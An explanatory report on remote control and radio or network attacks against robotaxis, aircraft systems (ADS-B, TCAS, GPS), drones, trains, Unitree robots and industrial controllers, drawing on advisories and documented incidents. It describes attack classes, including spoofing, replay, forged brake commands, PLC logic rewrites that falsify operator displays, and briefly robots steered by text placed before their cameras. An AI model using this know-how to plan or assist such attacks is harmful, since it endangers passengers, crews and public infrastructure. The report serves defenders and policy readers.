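With driverless taxis, remote workers also have access to the fleet. When the driving software can't handle a situation, the car sends one of them a request for help. Senator Edward Markey of Massachusetts wrote to seven companies in February 2026 to ask how this works, and *Remote Back Seat Operators* (Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, 2026) sets out their answers. All seven refused to disclose how often their staff step in.

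Most of the companies use remote assistance, in which a person answers a question or suggests a path and the car's software decides how to use that input. In remote driving, the person steers the car and controls its speed directly. In the control loop, a remote assistant supplies something like a sensor reading $y$ or a setpoint $r$, while a remote driver supplies the command $u$.

| Company | What remote staff can do | One-way delay reported |
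|---|---|---|
| Waymo | Advise; some US staff can prompt a stopped car forward at 2 mph | 150 ms from US centres, 250 ms from abroad |
| Tesla | Advise; drive at up to 10 mph as a last resort | None given |
| May Mobility | Approve or suggest driving choices | 100–140 ms, 500 ms at worst |
| Motional | Approve or suggest a path | 300 ms to the operator, 80 ms back |
| Nuro | Give limited, structured input | 200 ms |
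| Zoox | Give guidance that the car can ignore | 333 ms at worst |
| Aurora (trucks) | Give information or advice | None given |

Waymo has about 70 assistance staff on duty at a time for some 3,000 cars, according to Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026). That is one person for every 43 cars, too few for the staff to be driving them. About half the staff work in the Philippines. The Star's *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations* (2026) reports that Waymo has used the 2 mph prompt only in training.

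In a letter to autonomous vehicle companies, US Senator Markey warned that hostile actors who took over an overseas centre could gain "driver-like control of thousands of vehicles" (MLex, *US Senator Markey probes autonomous vehicle companies about remote operators*, 2026). Waymo's safety chief, Mauricio Peña, told senators, "You cannot actually hack into it, connect to it, and drive it remotely." SecureWorld's *Waymo Robotaxi 'Guidance' Operators Raise Security, Safety Concerns* quotes him and points out that the link needs protection even if nobody can steer through it.

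If the companies describe their designs accurately, Markey's phrase is too strong for the advisory designs. *Aurora Responses to Request for Information* (Interiano, 2026) states that neither staff nor outsiders can remotely control an Aurora truck on the road, because the truck is designed not to accept such control. May Mobility likewise says its staff cannot access the systems that govern speed, braking and steering. It also describes several safeguards on the advisory link, including certificates at both ends, a second login factor for staff and the rejection of expired commands. The letters offer no independent test of these claims.

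An intruder with an adviser's account could still do some harm. All seven companies told Markey that their cars would ignore dangerous advice, but his office cites a case, reported by the US National Transportation Safety Board, in which a Waymo car relied on incorrect information from a remote worker and illegally passed a school bus with its stop sign out. The worker made an honest mistake, but a malicious answer could have had the same effect. A car can reject advice that its own sensors contradict, such as a suggested path with an object in it, but it is much less able to reject a wrong answer to a question it asked because it was unsure.

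The intruder could also see through the car's outside cameras or ignore requests. The companies say their cars stop somewhere safe when they lose their connection. That protects the passengers, but an intruder who cut off a whole fleet could leave stopped cars all over a city.

Tesla's design would give an intruder more control. The company told Markey that staff may "temporarily assume direct vehicle control" after every other measure has failed, according to Engadget's *Tesla's robotaxis are reportedly remotely driven by humans, sometimes*. Someone who took over such a session could steer the car at a target without having to trick its software. The 10 mph limit would reduce the force of a collision, though a car at that speed can still badly injure a pedestrian. The limit would hold against an intruder who controls the operator's console if the car enforces it, but not if only the console's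 software does.

Remote driving is difficult even for authorized operators. Tesla has reported two low-speed crashes of its robotaxis in Austin, Texas, while remote operators were driving. One car mounted a kerb and hit a metal fence, and the other hit a construction barricade. These crashes are evidence about safety, not security, because neither was an attack. They can't give a crash rate without the distance driven.

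Delay is one reason for the difficulty, although nothing public shows that it caused these crashes. Markey's office cites research suggesting that 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous. A car at 10 mph covers about 4.5 metres a second, so the distance it travels during that delay is

$$d = vt = 4.5 \times 0.3 \approx 1.3 \text{ metres}$$

If the video takes 300 milliseconds to reach the operator and the command takes as long to return, a car travelling at 10 mph moves 2.7 metres in that time, not counting the operator's reaction time. At 60 mph it would move 16 metres, which is a good reason for a low speed limit. An attacker who can slow the connection could therefore make remote driving more dangerous, unless the car detects the delay and stops.

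The difference between remote advice and remote driving also depends on the security of the update channel. A car designed to take only advice from remote operators has no software function for accepting direct steering commands, but an intruder who could install new software could add one.

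## Radio commands to aircraft, drones, trains and robots

An attacker has to break into a company's computers to misuse a fleet server, but can reach the radio receiver in an aircraft, drone or train directly, because its antenna picks up any strong enough signal of the right kind. The receiver can reject a stranger's message only if genuine messages carry some proof of origin, and many of the messages that guide transport carry none.

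Much of this is because engineers designed most of these protocols between the 1970s and the 1990s, when few people could buy or build a suitable transmitter. A software-defined radio, a general-purpose transmitter whose signal comes from a program, can now imitate many of those transmitters. Replacing a protocol is slow because everyone who uses it has to change together. Aircraft, for example, exchange messages with control centres and other aircraft all over the world, so they would all need compatible equipment and a way to check one another's cryptographic keys.

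An attacker with a transmitter can do four things. Jamming fills a channel with noise so that the receiver gets nothing useful. In a replay, the attacker records a genuine message and sends it again later. A forged command is a new message that the machine accepts as an order, so the attacker supplies $u$ in the control loop. Forged position data, usually called spoofing, supplies a false reading $y$, which makes the machine's own controller steer it wrong. An authentication code stops forged commands, and a counter or timestamp covered by the code stops replays, as on a car's internal bus, but neither prevents jamming.

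### Aircraft surveillance and collision avoidance

Most airliners broadcast their identity, position, altitude and speed through a system called ADS-B (Automatic Dependent Surveillance–Broadcast), updating their position about twice a second. Air traffic controllers use it to follow traffic, and suitably equipped aircraft show nearby traffic to their crews. Each message is 112 bits long, too short to hold a full 128-bit authentication code. The aircraft's address takes up 24 of those bits, and another 24 are used to detect errors caused by noise.

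Someone who forges these broadcasts could put a nonexistent aircraft on a controller's screen. Controllers can compare the screen with radar, and ground stations can also time the signal. Suppose a message gives a position 30 km closer to station A than to station B. Radio waves travel at $3 \times 10^8$ metres a second, so the message should reach A first by

$$\Delta t = \frac{30{,}000}{3 \times 10^8} = 0.0001 \text{ seconds}$$

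or 100 microseconds. Any other gap means that the transmitter is somewhere else. A crew with a single receiver can't make this check.

Controllers and airlines also send text messages to the cockpit. In September 2026 the US Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, reported in *Aviation Cybersecurity* that weak authentication and encryption leave these messages open to interception and forgery. The report gives the example of a forged message cancelling a flight's clearance, which could cause delays or a safety problem. Pilots read these messages before acting on them, but have little way to check who sent them.

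The Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS) works without the ground. TCAS II, the version for larger aircraft, is for airliners with more than 30 seats or a maximum take-off weight above 33,000 pounds, according to the security firm Cyble. It sends a query to the transponders of nearby aircraft and works out each one's distance from the time the reply takes:

$$r = \frac{c\,(t - t_d)}{2}$$

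Here $c$ is the speed of light, $t$ the time between query and reply, and $t_d$ the fixed delay before a transponder replies. If two aircraft are within about half a minute of a collision, TCAS II issues a resolution advisory, an instruction to climb or descend. Pilots learn to follow it even when it contradicts a controller's instruction. On some Airbus models the autopilot can fly the manoeuvre itself.

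Researchers from Genoa University, the Swiss defence agency armasuisse and an Italian defence studies centre found two flaws in this standard. CISA's *Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS) II* (2025) made them public in January 2025. One lets an attacker create false aircraft on the cockpit display and possibly trigger unnecessary resolution advisories. The attack requires custom equipment that responds very quickly, because a timing error of one microsecond shifts the false aircraft by 150 metres, according to the formula above. CISA lists no mitigation for this flaw.

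The other flaw lets an attacker pose as a ground station and set TCAS's sensitivity so low that it stops issuing resolution advisories. It affects only aircraft whose transponders predate the DO-181F standard. Airlines can fix it by upgrading the transponder or by moving to TCAS's successor, ACAS X. For an attack to lead to a collision, two aircraft would still have to be on a collision course without the crews or controllers noticing.

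CISA says both attacks worked in a laboratory but need very specific conditions and are unlikely outside a laboratory, and that it knows of no real-world attack. It also calls them "not exploitable remotely", which seems to mean not exploitable over the internet, since CISA rates both as attacks from an adjacent network. The attacker needs a transmitter within radio range but doesn't need physical access to the aircraft.

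### Satellite navigation

A satellite-navigation receiver measures how long signals take to arrive from at least four satellites, and from those delays it calculates three coordinates and the error of its own clock. GPS satellites orbit about 20,200 km up, so their signals are very faint when they arrive. Signal power falls with the square of distance. If a jammer 20 km away transmits at the same power as a satellite, its signal arrives stronger by a factor of

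$$\left(\frac{20{,}200}{20}\right)^2 \approx 1{,}000{,}000$$

before allowing for differences between antennas. A cheap, weak jammer can therefore affect a wide area.

Spoofing takes more skill because the false signals have to pass as genuine. Europe's Galileo satellites have offered digitally signed navigation data since July 2025, which makes invented data easier to detect. But an attacker can still mislead a receiver by recording genuine signals and retransmitting them late, because their signatures remain valid. The receiver calculates distance from a signal's arrival time, so each microsecond of delay adds 300 metres.

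A false satellite position affects many of an aircraft's systems. *GNSS Jamming and Spoofing* (Franklin, 2026) lists flight management, terrain awareness and surveillance among those that depend on satellite navigation. The flight management computer guides the autopilot along the route, so an unnoticed position error can steer the aircraft off course. The aircraft may also broadcast the wrong position to others over ADS-B.

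Interference of this kind is now routine. IATA, the airlines' trade association, collects flight data from its members, and its *Global Navigation Satellite System GNSS Radio Frequency Interference* (2026) reports 28.1 GPS losses per 1,000 flights in 2021, 39.9 in 2023, 56.1 in 2024 and 57.1 in 2025. The 2025 figure is provisional and may rise as late reports come in. On these numbers, the rate doubled in four years, with nearly all of the increase before 2025. Interference was still spreading to new places, however. IATA and ALTA's *GNSS Signal Interference LATAM-CAR Region* (2026) reports a significant increase since September 2025 over Mexico, Panama, Colombia, Venezuela and the Caribbean.

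Incident reports rose faster, with jamming up 67% and spoofing up 193% from 2023 to 2025, according to IATA figures given in Creamer Media (2026). For January 2023 to September 2024, IATA (2025) counted 36,253 reports, or 0.77 per 1,000 flights, while the rate of losses in the flight data for those years was at least 50 times higher. The two datasets may cover different flights, but crews probably don't report most losses, so some of the rise in reports could come from greater awareness.

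An airliner that loses GPS can still navigate using inertial sensors, which track its motion from a known starting point, and radio beacons on the ground. False alarms may be the more insidious problem, because a crew that has heard several false warnings about mountains may hesitate at a real one. The same IATA data include 8,896 reports involving the ground proximity warning system, which compares the aircraft's position with a terrain map.

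Regulators have not kept up with the interference. GAO found that the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US regulator, had identified these threats but had not finished assessing their risks or defined a way to detect every threat in real time. The European regulator, EASA, updated its safety bulletin in July 2026 to add standard phrases for pilots and controllers to use when interference occurs (EASA, 2026).

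### From the passenger cabin to the flight controls

Passengers on many flights have an internet connection, which raises the question of whether one of them could reach the aircraft's controls. Designers usually divide an airliner's computers into three networks. The innermost runs flight control, engines and navigation, the next serves the airline's maintenance systems and crew information, and the outermost serves passengers.

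Most of the data flows outwards from the flight systems. The map on a seat-back screen needs the aircraft's position, for example, but sends nothing that the flight controls need. Some aircraft wiring enforces this direction physically. Under ARINC 429, a common standard, each pair of wires has one transmitter, and the other equipment connected to it can only receive. The airline's network is harder to isolate because mechanics use it to load new software into the aircraft.

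The best-known dispute about airliner security concerned that network. In 2018 Ruben Santamarta of the security firm IOActive found software for the Boeing 787 on a Boeing server open to the internet. At the Black Hat security conference in August 2019, he described memory errors in the 787's crew information and maintenance system. He argued that an attacker might enter from the passenger network or from outside, exploit these errors, and continue towards the flight-control network.

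Boeing replied that Santamarta had examined one part of the network without access to the rest. It said it had tested his scenarios, that other protections in the aircraft stopped them, and that none could affect a critical system. Santamarta had no 787 to test and acknowledged that he could not confirm how far an attacker would get. Nobody has publicly shown that an attacker can get out of the passenger network on a real 787 or send a command that reaches its flight controls. Boeing did not publish its tests, so outsiders can't check its claims.

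GAO's *Aviation Cybersecurity* (July 2026) says there have been no reports of successful cyberattacks on avionics, the electronics that control an aircraft. This is encouraging, but independent researchers have tested airliners much less than cars. The Leaf team bought its test bench on eBay and at a junkyard, but researchers can't get one for a 787 that way.

Regulators examine each aircraft design before it flies. Under the industry standard DO-326A, the manufacturer defines what needs protection and where outsiders could connect, identifies how an attack could affect safety, assesses the risks, adds protections and shows that they work. Companion documents cover the methods (DO-356) and the upkeep of the protections in service (DO-355).

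In the United States, the FAA still regulates aircraft cybersecurity through special conditions, which are rules it writes for a single aircraft design. It began doing this with the Boeing 787. The FAA's *Equipment, Systems, and Network Information Security Protection* (2024) proposed replacing these conditions with one rule for all large airliners, their engines and their propellers. Manufacturers would have to find and reduce the risks from what the FAA calls intentional unauthorised electronic interactions, and give airlines instructions for maintaining the protections. The FAA says this would mostly write current practice into law. Its definition of these interactions excludes jamming, so the rule would not address one of the most common forms of interference with aircraft.

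The rule is not yet in force. The FAA had not sent a final version to the White House budget office by 1 June 2026, according to Chemical Facility Security News' *Aircraft Cybersecurity Special Conditions* (2026). The FAA published another special condition that day, for new Honeywell electronics in the Boeing 757-200. In July, GAO still described the rule as a proposal.

Europe moved earlier, when EASA added cybersecurity to its design standards in 2020. A newer set of EU rules, Part-IS, extends the duty from aircraft to organisations, requiring airlines, manufacturers, repair shops, airports and air traffic services to assess and manage their information-security risks and report serious incidents. The rules began to apply to manufacturers and airports in October 2025 and to most others in February 2026. They cover weaknesses that an aircraft's design can't address, such as a mechanic's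 infected laptop or a server left open to the internet.

Some fixes are simple. In February 2026 the FAA ordered locks for network ports on certain Bombardier aircraft to prevent unauthorised access, according to National Law Review's *The Federal Aviation Administration Adopts New Airworthiness Directive for Bombardier Inc. Airplanes* (2026).

### Drone command links

A drone has no pilot on board who could question a suspicious command. A hand controller or ground station sends commands to the drone's flight controller, which adjusts the motors, and the drone sends back its position and battery level. Many drones use MAVLink, an open message format, for this traffic. In the original version of MAVLink, anyone who could reach the link and write a correctly formatted message could send the drone commands.

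MAVLink 2 added optional message signing. The operator loads the same 32-byte secret key into the drone and the ground station. Each signed message carries a timestamp and a 48-bit authentication code, which serve the same purposes as the counter and authentication code on a car's bus.

There are $2^{48}$ possible codes. At 1,000 guesses a second, an attacker would need

$$\frac{2^{48}}{1{,}000} \approx 2.8 \times 10^{11} \text{ seconds}$$

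or about 8,900 years, to try them all. The 24-bit codes on a car's bus would last less than five hours at that rate. So the signature is strong enough, but it protects only operators who turn it on and manage the keys. It also leaves the messages readable. Some drones encrypt the radio link itself, which can protect even unsigned commands.

Jamming needs a different response, because the drone has to do something when commands stop arriving. Operators choose this lost-link behaviour in advance. The drone may hover, land where it is, continue its planned route or fly back to its take-off point. The best choice depends on the location, since landing immediately is reasonable over a field but not over a motorway. Flying home is often the default, but it normally depends on satellite navigation, so a false position can still lead the drone astray.

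In June 2012, Todd Humphreys and his team at the University of Texas at Austin tested GPS spoofing on a small commercial helicopter drone at the White Sands Missile Range in New Mexico, with government permission. They transmitted false civilian GPS signals from a hilltop more than half a kilometre away while the drone hovered. The signals made its autopilot calculate that it was rising, so the drone dropped towards the ground to correct the error. A safety pilot with a manual controller took over before it hit.

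The team moved the aircraft without sending it a command or breaking into its software, so signing its command messages would not have stopped them. But their control was crude and brief. They made it dive, which is much easier than guiding a drone to a chosen landing spot, and they knew which aircraft it was and where it was. The result applied to civilian GPS, since military receivers can use encrypted signals.

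US regulators have since proposed cybersecurity requirements for drone operators and their service providers. *Hacker No Fly Zone*, a summary by the law firm Crowell, describes requirements that include limiting staff access, protecting networks and preparing for attacks. These measures would protect better against stolen logins than against an attacker's radio transmissions.

### Trains and the stop command

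On railways, a forged safety command can be dangerous. Polish trains have a feature called radio-stop, which lets a driver or dispatcher who sees danger halt every train in range at once. It uses an old analogue radio system, and the stop signal is the same fixed pattern for everyone, with nothing in it to identify the sender.

On the night of 25 August 2023, someone sent the radio stop signal near Szczecin, in north-west Poland, and about 20 trains stopped. Similar incidents followed elsewhere over the next two days. Some of the transmissions included the Russian anthem and part of a speech by Vladimir Putin, which suggested a political motive, but police in Białystok arrested two Polish citizens, one of them a police officer. Nobody was hurt, and trains were running again within hours.

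American freight trains have a similar weakness. A device on the last car measures the pressure in the brake pipe, the air line that runs the length of the train, and radios the reading to the locomotive. Releasing air from this pipe applies the brakes. In an emergency the driver can order the rear device to release air as well. The drop in pressure travels at only about 280 metres a second, so it takes almost nine seconds to travel the length of a 2,400-metre train. When both ends release air, it takes about half that time because the two drops meet in the middle.

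The radio link between a train's head-of-train and end-of-train devices relies on a checksum, which detects damage from noise but does not verify the sender. CISA's *End-of-Train and Head-of-Train Remote Linking Protocol (Update C)* (2025) warns that an attacker with a software-defined radio could forge brake commands, which could stop the train suddenly or make its brakes fail. The flaw, recorded as CVE-2025-1727, affects every version of the protocol, and manufacturers have confirmed it in products from Wabtec, Siemens and DPS Electronics. CISA knew of no attack that had used it.

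SecurityWeek's *Train Brakes Can Be Hacked Over Radio* reports that the industry had known about the problem for 20 years. A patch can't easily fix it, because a device that required authentication would ignore every locomotive that didn't yet provide it. Siemens says no software fix is planned. The Association of American Railroads, whose committee maintains the protocol, is working on new equipment and a replacement protocol.

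Poland's incidents are the stronger evidence because the attacks happened and had visible effects, mainly delays. The American flaw has no known victims but could be more serious, since a forged command might make the brakes fail as well as stop the train. Both systems respond to a stop command quickly and without authenticating it, which saves lives in a real emergency. A railway that adds authentication must also ensure that an expired key never blocks a genuine emergency stop. The harm from a false stop command depends on what the machine is doing when the command arrives.

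### Walking robots within Bluetooth range

Many robots share a weakness with household gadgets. They use Bluetooth during setup so that the owner can send them the Wi-Fi password from a phone. In September 2025, Andreas Makris and Kevin Finisterre disclosed UniPwn, an attack on this setup channel in Unitree robots. It affected two four-legged models, the Go2 and B2, and two humanoids, the G1 and H1, which share the same firmware.

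According to IEEE Spectrum's *Exploit Allows for Takeover of Fleets of Unitree Robots* (2025), Unitree robots encrypted their Bluetooth messages with keys that were built into the software and that Makris had already published. Anyone in Bluetooth range, typically tens of metres, could get complete control of the robot's computer. An infected robot could then find and infect others nearby. The researchers' published example only restarted the robot, so it proved access but did not show what an attacker could make the legs and arms do.

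Makris and Finisterre had contacted Unitree in May and went public after the company stopped answering in July. On 29 September Unitree said it had completed most of the fixes and would release them soon. Police in Nottinghamshire, England, were testing a Go2 at the time, and Makris said they had ignored his attempts to warn them.

A second attack, Olivier Laflamme's UniBLEed, followed within a year. Published in August 2026, it took over the education version of the G1 without pairing or a password. It combined Bluetooth flaws with the missing ownership check in Unitree's cloud service to give an attacker control of the computer that runs the robot's movement, cameras and speakers. Like UniPwn, it could spread between robots, but Security Affairs' *Hack One Robot, Reach the Next* points out that Laflamme tested this on only two robots in one room. Nobody knows how well the attack would spread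 among many robots, such as those in a warehouse.

Unitree handled Laflamme's findings much better. It fixed the cloud service in July, before he published, and paid him $6,700. Owners still had no confirmed firmware fix on 28 August, when The Hacker News covered the attack in *Two Unitree G1 EDU Humanoid Robot Flaws Enable Root RCE* (2026). On 1 September, Unitree released version 1.5.5.0, which reportedly blocks the attack, though Modern Robotics & A.I. notes that Laflamme has not checked it himself.

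Unitree gets much of this attention because researchers can afford its robots, but other makers have similar problems. Modern Robotics & A.I. reports that anyone on the internal Wi-Fi of a Ghost Robotics Vision 60, a four-legged robot that armed forces use, could steer it without a login. Spain's cybersecurity agency knew of no fix. A public database of robot flaws, built with help from VicOne, listed confirmed fixes for only 127 of its 255 robot-specific entries.

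Víctor Mayoral-Vilches, who runs the robot-security company Alias Robotics, told IEEE Spectrum that Unitree owners should turn off Bluetooth and connect their robots only to isolated Wi-Fi networks. That closes the radio route, but someone can also steer some AI-driven robots with text or signs placed in front of their cameras. Owners who want more protection have few good options, and Mayoral-Vilches said they would need to "hack the robot to secure it for real."

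## Industrial controllers reachable from outside the plant

Many of the controllers that run pumps, boilers and substations have an address on the internet, so an attacker can send them messages from another continent. By contrast, an attacker needs a transmitter nearby to forge a train's brake command or take over a robot by Bluetooth. In July 2026 somebody attacked the controllers of more than 30 water systems in Minnesota over the internet within two days.

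### What runs a plant

A PLC runs its control loop many times a second. Engineers often write its program in ladder logic, a graphical language modelled on the wiring diagrams of the relays that PLCs replaced. For a water tower, the program might start the pump when the level falls below 2 metres, stop it at 4 metres and raise an alarm at 4.5.

The operator screen, or human-machine interface (HMI), displays the level and has buttons for starting the pump or changing the 4-metre limit. The HMI reads values from the PLC's memory and writes new ones there. A SCADA (supervisory control and data acquisition) system does this for many sites, so one control room can supervise every pump in a county. Electricity substations often have no staff on site. The *Energy Sector Incident Report* by CERT Polska, Poland's national computer emergency team, describes how a controller called a remote terminal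 unit (RTU) connects such a substation to the grid operator's SCADA system.

An engineer changes a PLC's program from an engineering workstation, an ordinary computer with the manufacturer's programming software. The engineer edits a project file containing the ladder logic and the controller's settings, then sends it to the PLC, which runs the new version. The operator screen can change the setpoint $r$ or issue a command $u$, but the engineering workstation replaces the program $f$. Many PLCs have a key switch that blocks program changes in its "run" position. Because someone has to be on site to turn it, owners who rely on remote maintenance have a reason to leave it in another position.

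The people in the control room see only what the PLC reports. If an attacker rewrites the PLC's program to report 3 metres whatever the sensor measures, the screen will show 3 metres while the tank overflows.

### Protocols that obey any sender

Modbus, one of the most common industrial protocols, dates from 1979. A Modbus command specifies a device, a memory location and the value to write there. It has no field for a password or signature, so the PLC can't distinguish commands sent from the operator screen from those sent from a stranger's laptop. In *ICSLure* (2025), researchers tested this weakness on a decoy industrial network built to attract and record attackers. They sent Modbus commands that switched a PLC's outputs, which changed the state of a connected turbine and made it fail.

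The designers of Modbus, like those of the CAN bus, assumed that anyone who could connect was already inside. Modbus originally ran over a serial cable within the plant. Later versions put the same commands into Internet Protocol packets, which any router can forward. Several industrial protocols now have secure versions, but the equipment at both ends has to support them, and much of it is too old.

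An attacker can block chosen messages even when they are encrypted. The Brighter Side of News' *Researchers discover a new cyber threat to water and energy networks* reports on ICS-Sniper, an attack that a team at the University of British Columbia tested on laboratory models of water treatment. Working from a router between the plant and its cloud-based SCADA system, the team used the timing and size of encrypted messages to guess which ones mattered, and blocked those. In one test, clean-water pumping started about 15 minutes late, and in another, a simulated valve stayed open more than nine minutes too long. The attacker must first gain control of such a router, which is difficult.

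### Direct exposure to the internet

The most direct way into a plant's control system is through a PLC that has an internet address and no firewall. The exposure often comes from a cellular modem installed so that staff don't have to drive to a remote pumping station. CISA (2026) warned water utilities on 30 July that operators, vendors or contractors may have installed modems that are not in any records and that routine scans don't detect. In July attackers targeted more than 100 exposed water systems, commonly through PLCs connected directly to a cellular modem, according to a CISA statement quoted in Food Manufacturing's *Water System PLCs Flooded by Cyber Attacks*.

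Several companies scan the internet for industrial equipment. Censys' *2026 State of the Internet* (2026) counts roughly 134,000 exposed industrial hosts worldwide. Bitsight monitors 15 industrial protocols and detected an average of about 170,000 devices a month in 2025, according to Positive Technologies' *Bitsight* (2026).

The underlying data differ more than these totals do. When the SANS Internet Storm Center compared three scanning services, one found 54,770 devices using Modbus, another 33,036 and the third about 6,300. Some of the devices are decoys like the one in the *ICSLure* test, and *Analysis of Publicly Accessible Operational Technology and Associated Risks* (2025) warns that scanners sometimes mistake decoys for real equipment and vice versa. Device counts also overstate the number of sites because, as Flare's *After the Minnesota Water System Cyberattacks* points out, one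 installation often has several exposed addresses.

A scan usually doesn't show what a PLC does, and the same model might run a town's water supply or a car wash. Often it doesn't show who owns the PLC either. About 70% of the hosts that Censys finds are on consumer and mobile networks, where the registration data often name the telecoms company instead of the owner, so researchers who find an exposed controller may have nobody to warn. This may be one reason why controllers stay exposed after an attack. The security firm Securin found 791 controllers of one model attacked in July still reachable on 17 November, according to TechRadar's *'We need to stop confusing compliance with security'*.

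### Remote maintenance

Even a plant with no exposed PLCs usually gives engineers and contractors remote access. On 29 December 2025, during snowstorms and low temperatures, attackers used this route against at least 30 Polish wind and solar farms. Each farm's substation had one device that served as both firewall and remote-access gateway. It was reachable from the internet and let users log in with only a password. CERT Polska adds that the industry commonly reuses accounts and passwords across sites, so one stolen login could have given attackers access to many farms.

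Many of the farms had divided their internal networks into separate parts, but this didn't help because the attackers controlled the device that enforced the divisions.

CERT Polska's *Follow-Up Analysis of the 29 December 2025 Energy Sector Incident* reconstructs how the attackers moved from one wind farm to a heat and power plant that supplies about 50,000 people. The farm had a cellular router on a private mobile network that the grid operator used to communicate with substations. Any device on that network could connect to any other. The attackers searched the network, found a controller at the heat plant that still had its default password, and used it to enter the plant's control network.

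CERT Polska initially suspected that this controller had been exposed to the internet, but data on devices at Polish internet addresses ruled that out. An owner who had checked the exposure counts would therefore have found nothing wrong.

If every device on a private network can reach every other, the number of possible connections among $n$ devices is

$$\frac{n(n-1)}{2}$$

A private mobile network of 1,000 devices has 499,500 possible connections if every device can communicate with every other, but only 1,000 if each can communicate only with the grid operator. CERT Polska recommends this kind of isolation, and says that plants should trust a private mobile network no more than the internet if they can't verify its security. FBI and EPA's *Malicious Cyber Actors Targeting Water and Wastewater Sector Internet-Facing Programmable Logic Controllers* (2026) lists private mobile networks among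 its remedies for exposed modems. These networks hide a PLC from internet scans, but without isolation, compromised equipment belonging to anyone else on the network can still reach it.

### Crossing from the office network

Attackers can also enter through the office computers and look for a connection to the plant. The December attacks in Poland targeted a larger heat and power plant that supplies nearly half a million customers. Between March and July 2025, intruders in its network gained access to a server that manages staff logins and browsed machines with "scada" in their names. In December, attackers used the company's own administration system to distribute data-destroying malware, but security software on the computers blocked it. CERT Polska couldn't fully confirm that the same people were behind both intrusions. The December intruders had entered through a remote-access service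 that didn't require a second login factor, so the two routes overlap in practice.

In an older American case, from February 2020, ransomware spread from a gas operator's office network to its control network and encrypted the computers that operators used to monitor the process. According to Hammer's summary of CISA's findings in *The Password Was Still the Factory Default*, the ransomware did not affect the PLCs, and the company never lost control of the process. The company still shut the site down for about two days because running it without a full view of the process was itself risky.

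### What attackers controlled and what happened

| Case | What the attackers controlled | Physical result |
|---|---|---|
| Ukraine, December 2015 | Operator screens at three electricity distributors | About 225,000 customers lost power for up to six hours |
| Ukraine, December 2016 | Breaker controls at a transmission substation near Kyiv | Part of Kyiv lost power for about an hour |
| Saudi petrochemical plant, 2017 (Triton) | Engineering workstation for the safety system | The plant shut down safely |
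| Polish wind and solar farms, December 2025 | RTUs and other substation equipment | Remote control failed; generation continued |
| Larger Polish heat plant, December 2025 | Office network and administrator accounts | None; security software blocked the malware |
| Smaller Polish heat plant, December 2025 | Three models of PLC and network equipment | Steam turbine stopped briefly; customers kept heat and power |
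| US water utilities, July 2026 | Exposed PLCs | Pressure loss and flooding at some; boil-water notices |
| UK gas generator, July 2026 | Not public | Offline for four days |

The UK case has the least public evidence. Help Net Security's *Suspected Iran-linked attack knocked UK power plant offline for days* (2026) quotes the energy minister, Michael Shanks, who confirmed an incident at a "small-scale energy generator" but did not name it. ITPro's *Iranian cyber attack on UK power plant 'should concern every organization'* describes the plant as a small gas generator. The claim that Iranian hackers were responsible comes from The Telegraph's sources. Nobody has published how the attackers got in or whether they stopped the generator directly. Its owner may have shut it down as a precaution, in which case the four-day outage would mostly reflect how long recovery took.

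Attribution is uncertain elsewhere too. CERT Polska attributes the Polish attacks to a group linked to Russia's FSB security service, while the security firms ESET and Dragos attribute them to a different group with moderate confidence (The Hacker News, 2026). The FBI and EPA did not say who was behind the July water attacks. *FBI warns of cyberattacks targeting US water systems after incidents in Minnesota* (Turan, 2026) reports that US officials suspected Iran but had reached no firm conclusion, and were considering whether the attackers had disguised their identity.

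### Why access is not enough

An attacker who can write to a PLC can usually break something. Causing a particular physical effect is harder, because the attacker must understand the process, defeat the equipment that protects it and keep operators from correcting the fault.

Take the water tower again, and suppose an attacker wants it to overflow. The time this takes is

$$t = \frac{A\,\Delta h}{q_{in} - q_{out}}$$

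where $A$ is the tank's floor area, $\Delta h$ the height left to fill, and $q_{in}$ and $q_{out}$ the flows in and out. With an area of 100 square metres, one metre left to fill, 150 cubic metres an hour coming in and 100 going out, the answer is two hours. During that time, the program's own 4-metre limit, the alarm, a separate float switch or a bored operator could each end the attack. The attacker also needs to know which of the PLC's memory locations belongs to the pump. At a busy hour, when the town uses more water than the pump delivers, the tank won't overflow at all.

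The July attackers avoided most of this work. They changed the PLCs' network addresses and set passwords, which locked the operators out. The FBI and EPA say that the consequences depended on whether a PLC controlled equipment or only monitored it, what it was used for, and whether staff could switch to manual operation. Mondaq's *Rising Cyberattacks On U.S. Water Infrastructure* (2026) reports that one treatment plant in Minnesota went offline for a few hours. Flooding and pressure loss did occur, but the attackers probably didn't choose where. One utility found altered ladder logic at several sites, so some of the attackers may have been trying to do more than lock operators out.

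FBI, CISA and other agencies' *Iranian-Affiliated Cyber Actors Exploit Programmable Logic Controllers Across US Critical Infrastructure* (2026) describes attacks since at least March 2026 by a group that copied project files from exposed PLCs. At one victim, the group loaded an altered file that kept the ordinary logic but overrode the instructions that held the process within safe limits. The group's changes also disabled alarm and shutdown logic and falsified operators' displays. It made these changes with the manufacturers' own programming software. The advisory reports that only a few of the cases caused operational disruption and financial loss.

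Protection equipment has stopped attackers more capable than these. In a substation, a protective relay measures the current and opens a breaker when it detects a fault. Industroyer, the malware used near Kyiv in 2016, could use several grid protocols and opened breakers by itself. It also had a component for disabling protective relays, which failed because of an error. Dragos later inferred from the code that the attackers had wanted operators to restore power to unprotected lines, which could have damaged equipment. This would explain why the component was included. In Poland in 2025, attackers disabled relays at two sites by deleting the relays' files. A disabled relay causes no damage by itself, because the equipment it protects is in danger only when a fault occurs.

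Triton was an attack on a safety instrumented system, a separate set of controllers that shuts a plant down when pressure or temperature becomes dangerous. The attackers had reached the system's engineering workstation, and the controllers' key switch was in the position that allowed program changes. While the attackers were trying to install their own code, the controllers' redundant processors failed a consistency check and shut the plant down. If the code had worked, it might have caused no immediate harm, since the attackers would still have needed to make the process dangerous. But if they had done so, the safety system might not have shut the plant down.

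Operators are the remaining obstacle for attackers who can reach the controllers. In Ukraine in 2015, the attackers opened breakers through the operators' own screens, then damaged the devices that linked the control room to the substations and flooded a call centre with calls. Staff drove to the substations and closed the breakers by hand. At the smaller Polish heat plant, the attackers stopped the PLCs and locked them with a password. At about 7:30 in the morning, while the attackers were still in the network, staff began resetting the PLCs and reloading the programs from backups. Despite exploring the plant for a week beforehand, the attackers failed to connect to some of its motor drives, most likely because they had looked for them in the wrong place.

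### How often it happens

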